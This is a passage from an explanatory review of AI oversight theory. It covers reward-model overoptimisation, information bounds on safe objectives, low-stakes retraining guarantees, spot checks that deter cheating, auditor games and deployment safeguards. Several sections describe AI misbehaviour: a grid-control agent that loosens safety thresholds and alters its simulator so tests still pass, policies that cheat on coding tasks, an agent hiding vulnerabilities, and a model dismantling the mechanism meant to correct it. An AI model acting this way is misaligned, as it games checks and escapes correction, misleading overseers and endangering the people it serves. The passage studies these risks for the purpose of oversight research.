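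Selection makes the answers worse only if the judge's errors follow a different pattern among the answers that selection reaches. Length is a typical cause. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where writing more no longer helps.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a world that varies continuously, no level of average accuracy short of perfection in a judge rules this out. For any true value function and any limit, however small, on how often a proxy may differ from it by more than a set tolerance, there is a proxy that respects the limit and yet leads to the worst possible state when an agent optimises it without restraint. Roughly, this proxy copies the true function but adds a spike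 at the worst state, so thin that random sampling almost never lands on it.

In their railway example, which has a finite number of states, an agent controls two switches with four possible settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and if only one were bad, 3,000 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and that training would not naturally produce their spike. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on average accuracy, but does not show how often real judges have such flaws.

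In their experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans, whose labels were too expensive, and trained smaller judges on its choices. As optimisation pressure increased, the true reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, while the judge's own score kept rising. If d is that square root, choosing the best of n answers gives a true reward of d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the judge's errors outweigh it. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and then tested it with up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats.

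Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced the damage from overoptimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the size of these effects.

### A logarithmic return on human comparisons

Aouad and colleagues supplied such a formula in September 2026. They treat training as a choice from a large pool of possible responses, under these assumptions:

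- Each response has a true value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- A prompt makes some responses admissible. Each response is admissible with probability p, independently of the others and of its value.
- The judge's training data consist of M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the values nor the prompt that will arrive.
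- The starting policy picks an admissible response without any information about values, so it earns μ on average.
- The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K nats.

The gain from training is the trained policy's expected true value minus μ. Whatever the training method, this gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

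where the logarithm is natural and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. One of them measures pressure and the other measures data, and the proof limits the gain by each in turn.

Under the starting policy, the value of the chosen response is a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving the choice towards better responses raises the average value, and a standard inequality limits the gain at a given KL divergence K from the starting policy. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

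M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the responses in the data are admissible for the prompt. The policy cannot do better than the best of these, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The policy can also choose an average response, which adds the 1 inside the logarithm.

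The step about data does not depend on the quality of the labels. The same limit applies to comparisons with random mistakes and to perfect measurements of every response in the data. Under these assumptions, the company can raise the ceiling only by getting labels on more responses, even if its doctors never make mistakes.

Extra pressure is therefore useless once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). In the most favourable case, p = 1, setting K equal to log(1 + 2M) gives the number of comparisons needed at each level of pressure.

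| Pressure K | Comparisons needed | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 74 | 3.2σ |
| 10 nats | 11,000 | 4.5σ |
| 15 nats | 1.6 million | 5.5σ |
| 20 nats | 243 million | 6.3σ |

Going from 10 to 15 nats takes 148 times as many comparisons and raises the largest possible gain by 22%. The number of comparisons needed is also proportional to 1/p, where the paper treats p as a rough measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given message, reaching 10 nats takes 11 million comparisons instead of 11,000.

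These figures are minimums. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once, and let the policy choose among the admissible responses by rank. The gain then grows with the square root of min{K, log(p√(2M))}. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of no more than about √2 when K and M are large. The gap in comparisons is much wider. With p = 1, this method would need about 243 million comparisons to make full use of 10 nats, whereas the upper bound implies a minimum of 11,000. Each extra nat multiplies the number of comparisons needed by at least 2.7, and by 7.4 if the company uses this method.

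The bound caps the gain from optimisation but does not predict a fall. In the paper's construction, the judge scores each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. Optimisation beyond the useful limit therefore brings no further gain but does no harm, because the judge never overrates a response on average. The fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed requires a judge that overrates some responses, especially unfamiliar ones.

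### The test of the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as ground truth. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the large reward model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each judge then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average true reward each judge achieved with any number of answers.

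A curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) in this peak. For the smallest judge it accounted for 99.2%, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted all the answers by score instead of choosing the best one. Adding random mistakes that reversed about a third of the labels lowered R² to about 95–96%. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, or slightly better in the case of the smallest judge with noisy labels, although statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger judges with clean labels. These results are strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

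The good fit also doesn't depend on true rewards being normally distributed, which is one of the model's more artificial assumptions. True rewards were skewed in the four prompts the researchers examined.

But 8,192 draws amount to only about 8 nats, so the experiment did not directly test 15 or 20. It also involved no human labels and no training of a policy against the judges. Training may need a different number of nats for the same improvement, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than choosing the best of n answers. The same number of nats can therefore mean quite different amounts of selection, and a company cannot use the table to find a safe stopping point.

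### When an audit counts as data

M counts only the labels used to train the judge, so in this theory an audit helps only if the company acts on its results. It can add the doctors' verdicts to the judge's training data, which raises the ceiling, or use them to stop training where true reward peaks.

Finding the peak takes far less human data than moving it. If doctors grade 200 answers at each of ten levels of pressure, their 2,000 labels measure the share of good answers at each level to within about seven percentage points. Moving the peak from 10 to 11 nats takes about 19,000 extra comparisons, even when p = 1. The experiment relied on this kind of audit, because the researchers used the true reward to find the best number of draws for each judge.

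An audit that feeds nothing back also needs exponentially more checks as optimisation pressure rises, if it takes place once, before training, and has to rule out exploitable errors. Suppose the judge overrates a fraction ε of the starting model's answers. A policy that writes only overrated answers has a KL divergence from the starting model of at least log(1/ε), so an error that affects one answer in a thousand can spread to every answer at 6.9 nats. To exclude this at K nats, the audit must show that ε is below e^(−K), which by the rule of three takes about 3e^K random checks that find no error. That is about 450 checks for 5 nats, 66,000 for 10 and 9.8 million for 15. Even this many cannot exclude partial exploitation, because half of a policy's answers can be overrated at less than half the KL divergence.

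Doctors need to check far fewer answers if they check what the policy is writing now, because an error that training exploits becomes common in those answers. In the example with 4,096 draws, 98% of the chosen answers are overrated, so the first one a doctor reads will almost certainly reveal the problem. Checks during training avoid the exponential amount of human data needed for a guarantee before training, because they find the error after it has spread.

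### The information needed for a safe objective

Aouad and colleagues put a bound on how much a judge's training data can help. In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues asked how much information it takes to prevent a disaster. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could forbid this trick once someone had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

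In the formal model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes, and the agent receives a proxy for it. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses a policy that maximises the proxy. The theorem gives the number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so if verdicts were the only source of this information, the designer would need at least as many verdicts as bits.

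The model uses two reference points. The contemporary value is the best that an agent can do without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is what the designer can expect when a fully capable agent maximises an unrelated goal, and in the cases the paper is about, it is far worse than the contemporary value. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V, which lies between these two values.

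A simple case shows where the bits come from.

1. Every possible outcome belongs at random to one of L groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, and the designer does not know which.
2. In every group, a small share s of the outcomes is safe.
3. The agent discovers which group is attainable and picks the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest.
4. Since any group may turn out to be the attainable one, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly all of them.
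5. Knowing what is safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the information needed for each group adds up.

If the agent is to end up safe with probability V, each group takes at least D bits on average, where

D = V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s)).

This is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability s. The proxy needs at least L × D bits in total. With a million groups, one safe outcome in a thousand, and a 90% chance of safety, D is 8.5 bits and the total is 8.5 million bits, or about one megabyte. Collecting that much information from doctors' verdicts, at five minutes each, would take about 350 working years.

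The general theorem keeps the two-factor form but replaces L with 1/a, where a is the highest probability, averaged over the environments that might be real, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. Marklund and colleagues interpret 1/a as the length of a contingency plan, since a designer who names a safe outcome needs another in case the first can't be achieved. The theorem also replaces s with the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that goes with it. This factor roughly tracks the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome.

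The length of the contingency plan matters much more than the rarity of safe outcomes. Making safe outcomes a thousand times rarer only doubles the total in the simple case, to about 17.5 million bits, whereas having a thousand times as many groups makes the total a thousand times larger.

For the grid agent, the paper suggests that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be prohibitive. This estimate is questionable because the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe future, not to describe one in full. The number of bits depends on how rare safe futures are. If one in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long each description is. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all physically possible arrangements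 of a power grid, most of which would not work, but the theorem does not establish this.

### How far the assumptions carry the result

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so nothing learned about one outcome applies to another. Human values, however, are related across outcomes. For example, a doctor who says that a feverish baby under three months needs to be seen urgently has settled many cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes form clusters and the agent generalises perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters.

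The contingency plan then has to cover clusters instead of single outcomes. The paper argues that the plan may be just as long, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If that is true, reaching some outcome in a cluster is no easier than reaching a particular one. But if a cluster represents a broad rule, such as "keep the protective thresholds where they are", some outcome that obeys it will be attainable in nearly every environment, so the plan can be very short. The result therefore depends on how broadly human values generalise, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of this to future work.

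Information from any source counts towards the total. A proxy built on a large language model starts with whatever the model learned about human values from its training text. If Garriga-Alonso is right that models learn most of what they need this way, the proxy may already have much of the information, and human labels only have to supply the rest. Someone would still have to check that the proxy uses what the model learned.

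The result depends even more on the assumption of a fixed objective, meaning that the designer specifies the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never revises it. In the simple case, a designer who could wait until the attainable group was known would need to describe a safe outcome in that group alone, which takes 8.5 bits instead of 8.5 million. Marklund and colleagues say more generally that an agent could do better by learning preferences as it goes. The designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn what people want from the environment itself. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

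Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already estimated the benefit of fresh feedback for ordinary training. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, and training a new judge on new human data before each, adds βd log k to the true reward. Going from ten rounds to a hundred only doubles the gain, from 2.3βd to 4.6βd, so the returns diminish here too. The prediction assumes that every new judge is as good as the last, and the researchers expected it to fail when the rounds become very short.

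The theorem also covers only objectives that evaluate outcomes, not those that evaluate actions directly, such as rewarding an agent for imitating people. The medical judge falls somewhere in between. It evaluates an answer without information about what happens to the baby, and the policy can write any answer to a given message, so it needs no list of alternatives in case one proves unattainable. The theorem fits an agent that runs a power grid for months much better than a chatbot whose answers are judged one at a time. It also does not directly cover a system that has finished training and no longer explicitly optimises anything, which is how companies deploy most models. Marklund and colleagues call for research on when such frozen systems are safe.

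Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since changed how they define a catastrophe. Their November paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, calls it "problematic" to define one by what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because that definition depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. They now compare the value people would enjoy if nobody deployed the agent with the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this is the difference between a city a player has spent months building and a random heap of blocks. The change leaves the inequality in the March paper intact, but weakens the case for calling everything below its threshold a catastrophe.

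### Goldilocks' Law

If a safe objective needs too much information, the designer can limit the agent instead. Marklund and colleagues penalise the agent for moving away from harmless default behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, so that a single number sets the optimisation pressure. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, the agent can do better than the contemporary value with some proxy within that limit and some positive level of pressure. The only condition is that the default policies sometimes differ in true value, so that choosing between them can bring a gain. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too little pressure achieves nothing and too much leads to catastrophe.

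Despite the name, the proof shows only that, for a proxy built from a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, true value starts to rise as optimisation pressure increases from zero. It does not show how large the gain is, where the safe range ends, or whether the company's actual judge resembles this proxy. But it does explain why light training is comparatively safe. The first small step helps whenever the judge's scores are positively correlated with true value across the starting model's answers. A spot check of those answers can measure the correlation.

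A stricter limit on optimisation pressure makes a spot check even more useful. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of actions, ranked by score. If it samples from the top tenth of the starting model's answers, no kind of answer can become more than ten times as common as it was. The company's 3,000 clean checks, which bound the rate of bad answers at 0.1%, would then bound it at 1% after optimisation, even if the judge ranked every bad answer at the top. However, a quantilizer improves answers less than picking the highest-scoring one does. With a perfect judge and normally distributed values, an answer from the top tenth averages about 1.75σ above the mean, compared with about 3.6σ for the best of 4,096 answers.

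### Pressure, stakes and the case for pessimism

These results support the view that human checking must grow with optimisation pressure. For an objective fixed in advance, each additional nat of pressure multiplies the number of comparisons needed, and the number of clean checks needed before training grows just as fast. Instead of collecting more data, a company with 11,000 comparisons can limit the pressure to what they support. It loses little because the gain grows so slowly with pressure.

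The theory gives only a weak reason to audit more when more is at stake. In the simple case, raising the required chance of safety from 90% to 99% increases the information needed to describe the objective by only about 15%, from 8.5 million bits to 9.8 million. The main reason to audit more is statistical, because under the rule of three it takes more checks to demonstrate that the system meets the higher standard.

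The theory gives weaker support to the view that no amount of human auditing is enough. Cross and colleagues show that average accuracy can never rule out every disaster under unlimited optimisation, but people can limit how much they optimise. The other two bounds are large but finite. The pessimists' main worry is that people cannot tell good work from bad. None of the three results addresses this, because they all measure success by true values that people can in principle supply. They do add a separate reason for pessimism, since even doctors who never made a mistake would run out of time.

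That reason is strongest when people have to anticipate everything. In the simple case, waiting until the situation is known reduces the information needed by a factor of a million. This helps only if people see the situation before the agent acts on it, or can repair the damage afterwards.

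## When occasional checks are enough: the theory of correctable errors

Many of a judge's mistakes are easy to fix. If the medical judge rewards long-winded answers about mild fevers, parents lose a few minutes each, the doctors notice the pattern, and the next round of training removes it. In 2021, Christiano defined a low-stakes setting in which a developer can rely on such repairs. In this setting, a small number of decisions never matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period far longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

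The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well ever after. (Here ρ is a cost, not a correlation.)
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The developer can train on everything up to one decision in time for the decision k places later.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is to keep regret, the value lost compared with using an aligned model, to the order of ρk√T. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, so that ρ = 1, the delay k is 1,000 answers, and the service gives T = 100 million answers. Ignoring constants, the regret is at most 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million, or 10% of the value at stake. Over 10 billion answers, it is at most 100 million, or 1%. The share shrinks as T increases because √T grows more slowly than T.

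Christiano's formula is looser than necessary. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) builds on a 2002 method that runs about k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has the feedback on its last decision before its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions with a regret of about ρ√(T/k), so the total regret is about ρ√(kT). In the example, that is about 320,000, or 0.3% of the value at stake.

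Neither formula gives a useful guarantee if a single decision can be very harmful. Suppose one answer in the 100 million could do a million times as much harm as any other, perhaps because a hospital copies it into its dosing software. Then ρ is a million, and Christiano's bound allows a loss about 100,000 times as large as everything at stake. Even with the tighter formula, the company would need 10^17 answers, or about 270 million years at a million answers a day, to bring the bound down to 10%.

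### Why retraining keeps the loss small

The bound comes from online learning, the theory of learners that make repeated decisions and get feedback as they go. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) begins with a game in which an adversary picks numbers between 0 and 1 and a player tries to guess them, with a loss each round equal to the squared error. If the player always guesses the average of the past numbers, their total loss after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T more than that of the best single guess in hindsight. After 100 million rounds, that difference is at most about 78. The bound holds even if the adversary chooses each number after seeing the guess, so it doesn't depend on the player being able to predict the next number.

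Christiano applies the same idea to an AI system as follows.

1. Assume a perfect objective, so that the developer can compute the value of making any given decision now and behaving well from then on. For simplicity, let k = 1.
2. Imagine a run in which an aligned model makes every decision. Replace its decisions with the actual model's, one at a time, from first to last.
3. Each replacement costs the difference in value between the two decisions, which is at most ρ. The last replacement produces the actual run, so these costs add up to the total regret.
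4. Each cost is also the gap between the two models' scores on a case that the developer trains on. The total is therefore the regret of an online learner.
5. If the loss is convex and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model a little after each batch of examples, keeps this regret to the order of ρ√T.

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads towards the best setting. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano concedes that nobody can prove much about them, but he expects a similar bound to hold. He argues that poor optimisation would hold back aligned and unaligned models alike, and that any workable alignment method must come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments he knew of were consistent with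 this view, and he said he would change his mind if other experiments were not.

*Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) shows that a learner can still achieve regret of order √T without convexity if it has a procedure that finds the best model for any collection of past losses. Real training isn't guaranteed to find that model, so the theory still needs a proof about optimisation rather than more human data.

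The guarantee also holds only while training continues. In an earlier online discussion, Christiano agreed with a critic that a model could train well and then perform arbitrarily badly in deployment until corrective data reached it. And because the bound limits only the total regret, the mistakes could all come in a row. A regret of 10 million could be 10 million consecutive worst-possible answers, or ten days of the medical service at a million answers a day.

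### How few decisions people can check

The developer does not need feedback on every decision. If people check a random share x of decisions, and the model makes each decision before anyone knows whether it will be checked, then the checked cases account for a share x of the total regret on average. If feedback arrives without delay, the regret on the xT checked cases is about ρ√(xT). Dividing by x gives a total of about ρ√(T/x), so checking 1% of decisions instead of all of them makes the bound ten times larger.

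With a delay, sparse checking weakens the guarantee even less. A delay of k decisions spans only xk checked ones. As long as xk is at least 1, the regret on the checked cases is about ρ√(xk × xT), and dividing by x gives ρ√(kT), the same as for checking everything. With a delay of 1,000 answers, the company can therefore check one answer in a thousand and keep a guarantee of the same order. Most of the worst-case loss comes from the wait for retraining, which more checks would not shorten. For 100 million answers, this means 100,000 checks, or about four working years of a doctor's time.

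This is the best theoretical case for occasional checks, but it holds only if the doctors' verdicts determine what the policy learns. If unchecked answers keep the judge's score, the policy also learns from the judge's errors. The company could avoid this by applying the doubly robust correction, which uses the doctors' verdicts to adjust the judge's scores, but the corrected scores are noisy when x is small.

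### The judge must still be right

In Christiano's argument, low stakes remove the need to foresee new cases, but the objective must still be right on the cases people check. Suppose the doctors consistently prefer answers that are worth 0.05 less than the best available. The total loss is 5 million over 100 million answers and 500 million over 10 billion. The average loss stays at 5% however long the service runs, because retraining makes the policy better at producing what the doctors prefer.

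Nobody can compute the true value of every decision either, since the best choice may depend on facts that emerge only years later. Christiano therefore aims only for the system to do as well in expectation as an aligned model would, given what people know at the time.

He also warns that low stakes do not make a system safe. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, no single decision could do much damage. The situation could still deteriorate piece by piece if people did not understand what any of the pieces did. Checking more pieces would not help, because the people checking them would approve them.

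Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal in his alignment newsletter, liked it as a way to set aside the problem of new kinds of cases, but doubted that it was an especially clean way to divide up alignment. He suggested assuming instead that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano answered that this has no clear meaning when several rewards fit the training data equally well. Shah then noted that the low-stakes assumption is about the AI's environment rather than the AI itself, so a researcher cannot easily satisfy it by assuming away the hard part of a solution. Christiano agreed that this advantage was probably the main reason he liked the assumption.

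The same feature makes it useful against the judge-alignment regress. A company can often use the system's permissions and its own release schedule to establish how much harm one answer can do and how soon it can retrain, without relying on another model to check the judge's values. But it still has to establish that its doctors' verdicts are sound. A proposed safety case based on debate relies on the low-stakes setting for part of its argument.

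### Fewer checks or better ones

In 2022, Jacob Hilton, who worked on that year's overoptimisation experiments, asked how much human data alignment will need in the long run. He treats finding a good objective as a problem of data quality, because errors in the data can make training favour an unaligned model. If developers need a great deal of data, they must delegate the work, train and supervise the people who do it, and guard against sabotage. One reader compared this to Google's search evaluations, in which thousands of professional raters follow a 200-page handbook. If developers need only a little data, experts can scrutinise every item, and the public might even help choose the experts.

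Hilton found arguments on both sides. Larger pretrained models learn from fewer examples, and once a model understands what people mean by alignment, telling it to be aligned takes very little information. But a reward carries little information per trial, and models trained from scratch have needed tens or hundreds of millions of trials to master simple video games. Harder and more specialised tasks may also require more instruction about what people want.

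One reader thought a few hundred hours of feedback was a good target. Hilton replied that recent projects had used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably pay for more than a hundred times as much if safety required it.

Developers can also mix a large amount of rough data with a small amount of careful data. Hilton therefore asked more generally how likely alignment is for a given trade-off between data quality and quantity. The low-stakes bound offers a simple way to compare two options. With ρ = 1 and no delay, the share of value lost while learning is about one divided by the square root of the number of checks. Any systematic error adds to this loss.

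Suppose the company can pay for 8,000 hours of doctors' time. That would buy 96,000 verdicts from five-minute checks or 8,000 from hour-long checks. If systematic error reduces the value by 2% for the quick verdicts and 0.2% for the slow ones, the totals are as follows.

| Type of check | Verdicts | Loss while learning | Systematic loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 96,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 2.3% |
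| One hour | 8,000 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The error rates are invented, but the comparison shows when quality matters more. The quick checks would be better only if their systematic error were less than about 1%.

### Spot checks as a deterrent

Checks can also discourage cheating by making it unprofitable. Suppose a policy faces a programming task that it would fail honestly, but it can cheat in a way that the judge accepts. In the notation of Li and colleagues, an answer that passes earns a, an honest failure earns b, and a caught cheat earns c. If people check a random share q of passing answers and always recognise cheating, a cheat earns (1 − q)a + qc on average. This is less than b when

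q > (a − b)/(a − c).

The numerator is the gain from cheating, and the denominator is the gap between passing and being caught. In one of Li and colleagues' programming environments, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so the gain is 3.

| Score for a caught cheat (c) | Penalty gap (a − c) | Share of passing answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as for an honest failure | 3 | all of them |
| −2.5 | 6 | more than 50% |
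| −26.5 | 30 | more than 10% |
| −296.5 | 300 | more than 1% |

A 1% check therefore needs a penalty gap more than a hundred times the gain. Li and colleagues used a score of −2.5. Random audits of a third of passing answers did not stop the cheating, as the inequality would suggest.

A developer cannot always make the penalty that large. Many training methods compare the answers to the same prompt and rescale the scores by their spread. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of 16, the rescaled score of a caught cheat cannot fall below −3.75, whatever the penalty. If one penalty dominates the group, the other 15 answers each score about +0.25, including any undetected cheats.

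When cheating is rare, the policy also has few caught cheats to learn from. If one answer in a thousand is a cheat, a training run of 300,000 answers contains about 300 cheats, and checking 1% of answers catches about three. The inequality describes the average push against cheating, but with only three caught cheats, the actual push may be very different from that average.

### When the auditor also responds to rewards

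Two papers from May 2026 examine oversight that adapts while the system runs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the economics of law enforcement. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides which answers to challenge. Both learn from rewards. The solver has a reason to behave only if the audit rate exceeds the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty gap, the same deterrence condition as before.

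The auditor gains by catching bad answers and loses by auditing good ones. Once the solver behaves well, auditing brings mostly costs, so the auditor does less of it, and misbehaviour pays again. In the simplest version of the game, the two balance when the share of aligned answers equals

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

The solver's penalty does not appear in this formula. Suppose a catch adds 1 to the payoff, an audit subtracts 0.1 and a false alarm subtracts 0.2. At the balance point, 75% of answers are then aligned. If the penalty gap rises from 10 to 100 times the solver's gain, the audit rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the share of aligned answers stays at 75%. Raising the reward for a catch to 10 increases that share to 97%. The balance is not generally stable, so Agarwal and colleagues use a controller that keeps adjusting the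 rewards during training.

They also propose a way to add human checks. The auditor flags answers as wrong, and a judge, who could be a person, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random draw happens only after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither model has access to it. Some of the solver's mistakes therefore still reach the judge even if the auditor never flags anything. The judge's verdict can then be used to penalise both models for mistakes the auditor missed.

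In one example, a human judge reviews a random 1% of answers, plus any that the auditor flags, and condemns 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones it reviews. If the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a penalty gap of about twice the solver's gain is enough to deter the solver. If the auditor flags nothing, the gap has to be 125 times the gain. Flagging therefore allows a smaller penalty gap but gives the judge more work. If one answer in ten is wrong, the judge has to review about 16% of all answers instead of 1%.

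Agarwal and colleagues say that random review guarantees only some chance of exposure. Deterrence can still fail if the penalty is too small, or if the auditor flags right answers more often than wrong ones. Their estimates of the system's value are also based on the values the judge assigns to the answers, so any error in those values carries over into the estimates.

Their experiment tested the adaptive rewards but not the random review. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs or declined to answer, and ground-truth tests scored its programs throughout. With adaptive rewards, wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of samples, while under the main alternatives they ended at about 60% or higher. On a separate benchmark, wrong programs made up 57% of samples with adaptive rewards and 84% with a simple fixed reward, but the model trained with adaptive rewards declined so often that it solved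 fewer tasks overall. These results come from one training run per method.

### A guarantee during deployment

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to control how often a deployed agent does something harmful. For each decision, the agent proposes several actions and rates their usefulness. Weaker overseer models also score each action, and the system adds up how far their scores differ from those they give a safe default. It then picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this total, so a larger λ makes it more cautious.

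After each decision, λ rises if the action turned out to be harmful and falls slightly if it did not. With a target rate of 1%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 99 harmless ones lower it. Let λ* be the level at which the system always chooses the safe default, λ₀ the starting level and η the size of the adjustments. After n decisions, the share of harmful actions is at most

target + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

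If λ* is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the system can exceed its target by at most 11 harmful actions, however long it runs. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations and the overseers are bad, as long as the overseers score every non-default action at least slightly differently from the default. However, bad overseers make the system too cautious to be useful.

In a test on 300 real software problems, an agent was told to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough solution about half the time. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers. With a target of 5%, the system chose a vulnerable solution 5.0% of the time, as guaranteed, and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the quickest solution, which was never sabotaged, solved 12.0%, while always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but let through vulnerabilities 55% of the time. The system therefore met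 its target but gave up most of the additional problems that the most thorough solutions solved.

This guarantee no longer depends on the overseers' values, but it does require accurate feedback about harm. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the feedback average out, that a delay of D decisions adds at most D/n to the bound, and that a consistent bias can leave a lasting error as large as the bias. In their test, the system received accurate feedback after every decision, rather than only after occasional checks.

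Suppose the company instead checks a random 1% of decisions and counts each harmful one it finds as a hundred. The feedback is right on average but very noisy. Overman and Bayati's formula for noisy feedback would require about 150 million decisions, or 1.5 million checks, to bring the noise term below one percentage point with 95% confidence. A sharper analysis should give lower numbers, since harmful actions are rare. They say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

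### What makes errors uncorrectable

A low average error rate is not enough when a single error can be irreversible. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe is practically certain over 100 million decisions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore require an agent's total risk, not just its average risk, to approach that of a human mentor. They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid catastrophe.

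Asking the mentor only rarely can be enough under stronger conditions. The mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for such cases whose rate of questions and total excess risk both fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a follow-up, describes the approach as acting alone in familiar situations and asking for help in unfamiliar ones. Because this protection depends on checking unfamiliar cases before the agent acts, a doctor who reviews a random 1% of yesterday's answers does not provide it.

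Splitting a large task into small decisions reduces the stakes only if the decisions do not all go wrong together. A vote among copies of one model cannot correct an error they all share. If a thousand clinics rely on the same model, one flaw in its advice on doses can reach all of them before anyone retrains the model. In the bound, those thousand decisions are closer to one decision with a thousand times the potential harm.

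**Slow detection.** The delay k is measured in decisions rather than time. If a service retrains within a day, k is 1,000 when it gives 1,000 answers a day and a million when it gives a million. With ρ = 1 and 100 million answers in total, that increase in k raises even the tighter bound from 0.3% of the value at stake to 10%. If the service gives a million answers a day and a harmful pattern takes a hundred days to show up in patients' health, all 100 million answers will have gone out before the company can learn from the first.

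**Interference with retraining.** Every bound of this kind assumes that the corrections reach the model. Christiano regards the hardest case as a model that fails in an unfamiliar situation by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. His low-stakes setting excludes this by requiring that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from people. A company that relies on this setting has to show that its model cannot alter the doctors' verdicts, the training data or the process that installs new versions.

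## Whether people can check models that surpass them: arguments and theory

Marklund and colleagues' theorem and the guarantees for spot checks and retraining all assume that people can give correct verdicts if they have enough time. The most pessimistic answer to the regress is that people cannot do this when the model they are checking knows more than they do.

Suppose 5% of the medical model's answers are bad, but 40% of those bad answers would look right to any doctor. Doctors auditing the model would then find a failure rate of about 3%, no matter how many answers they checked.

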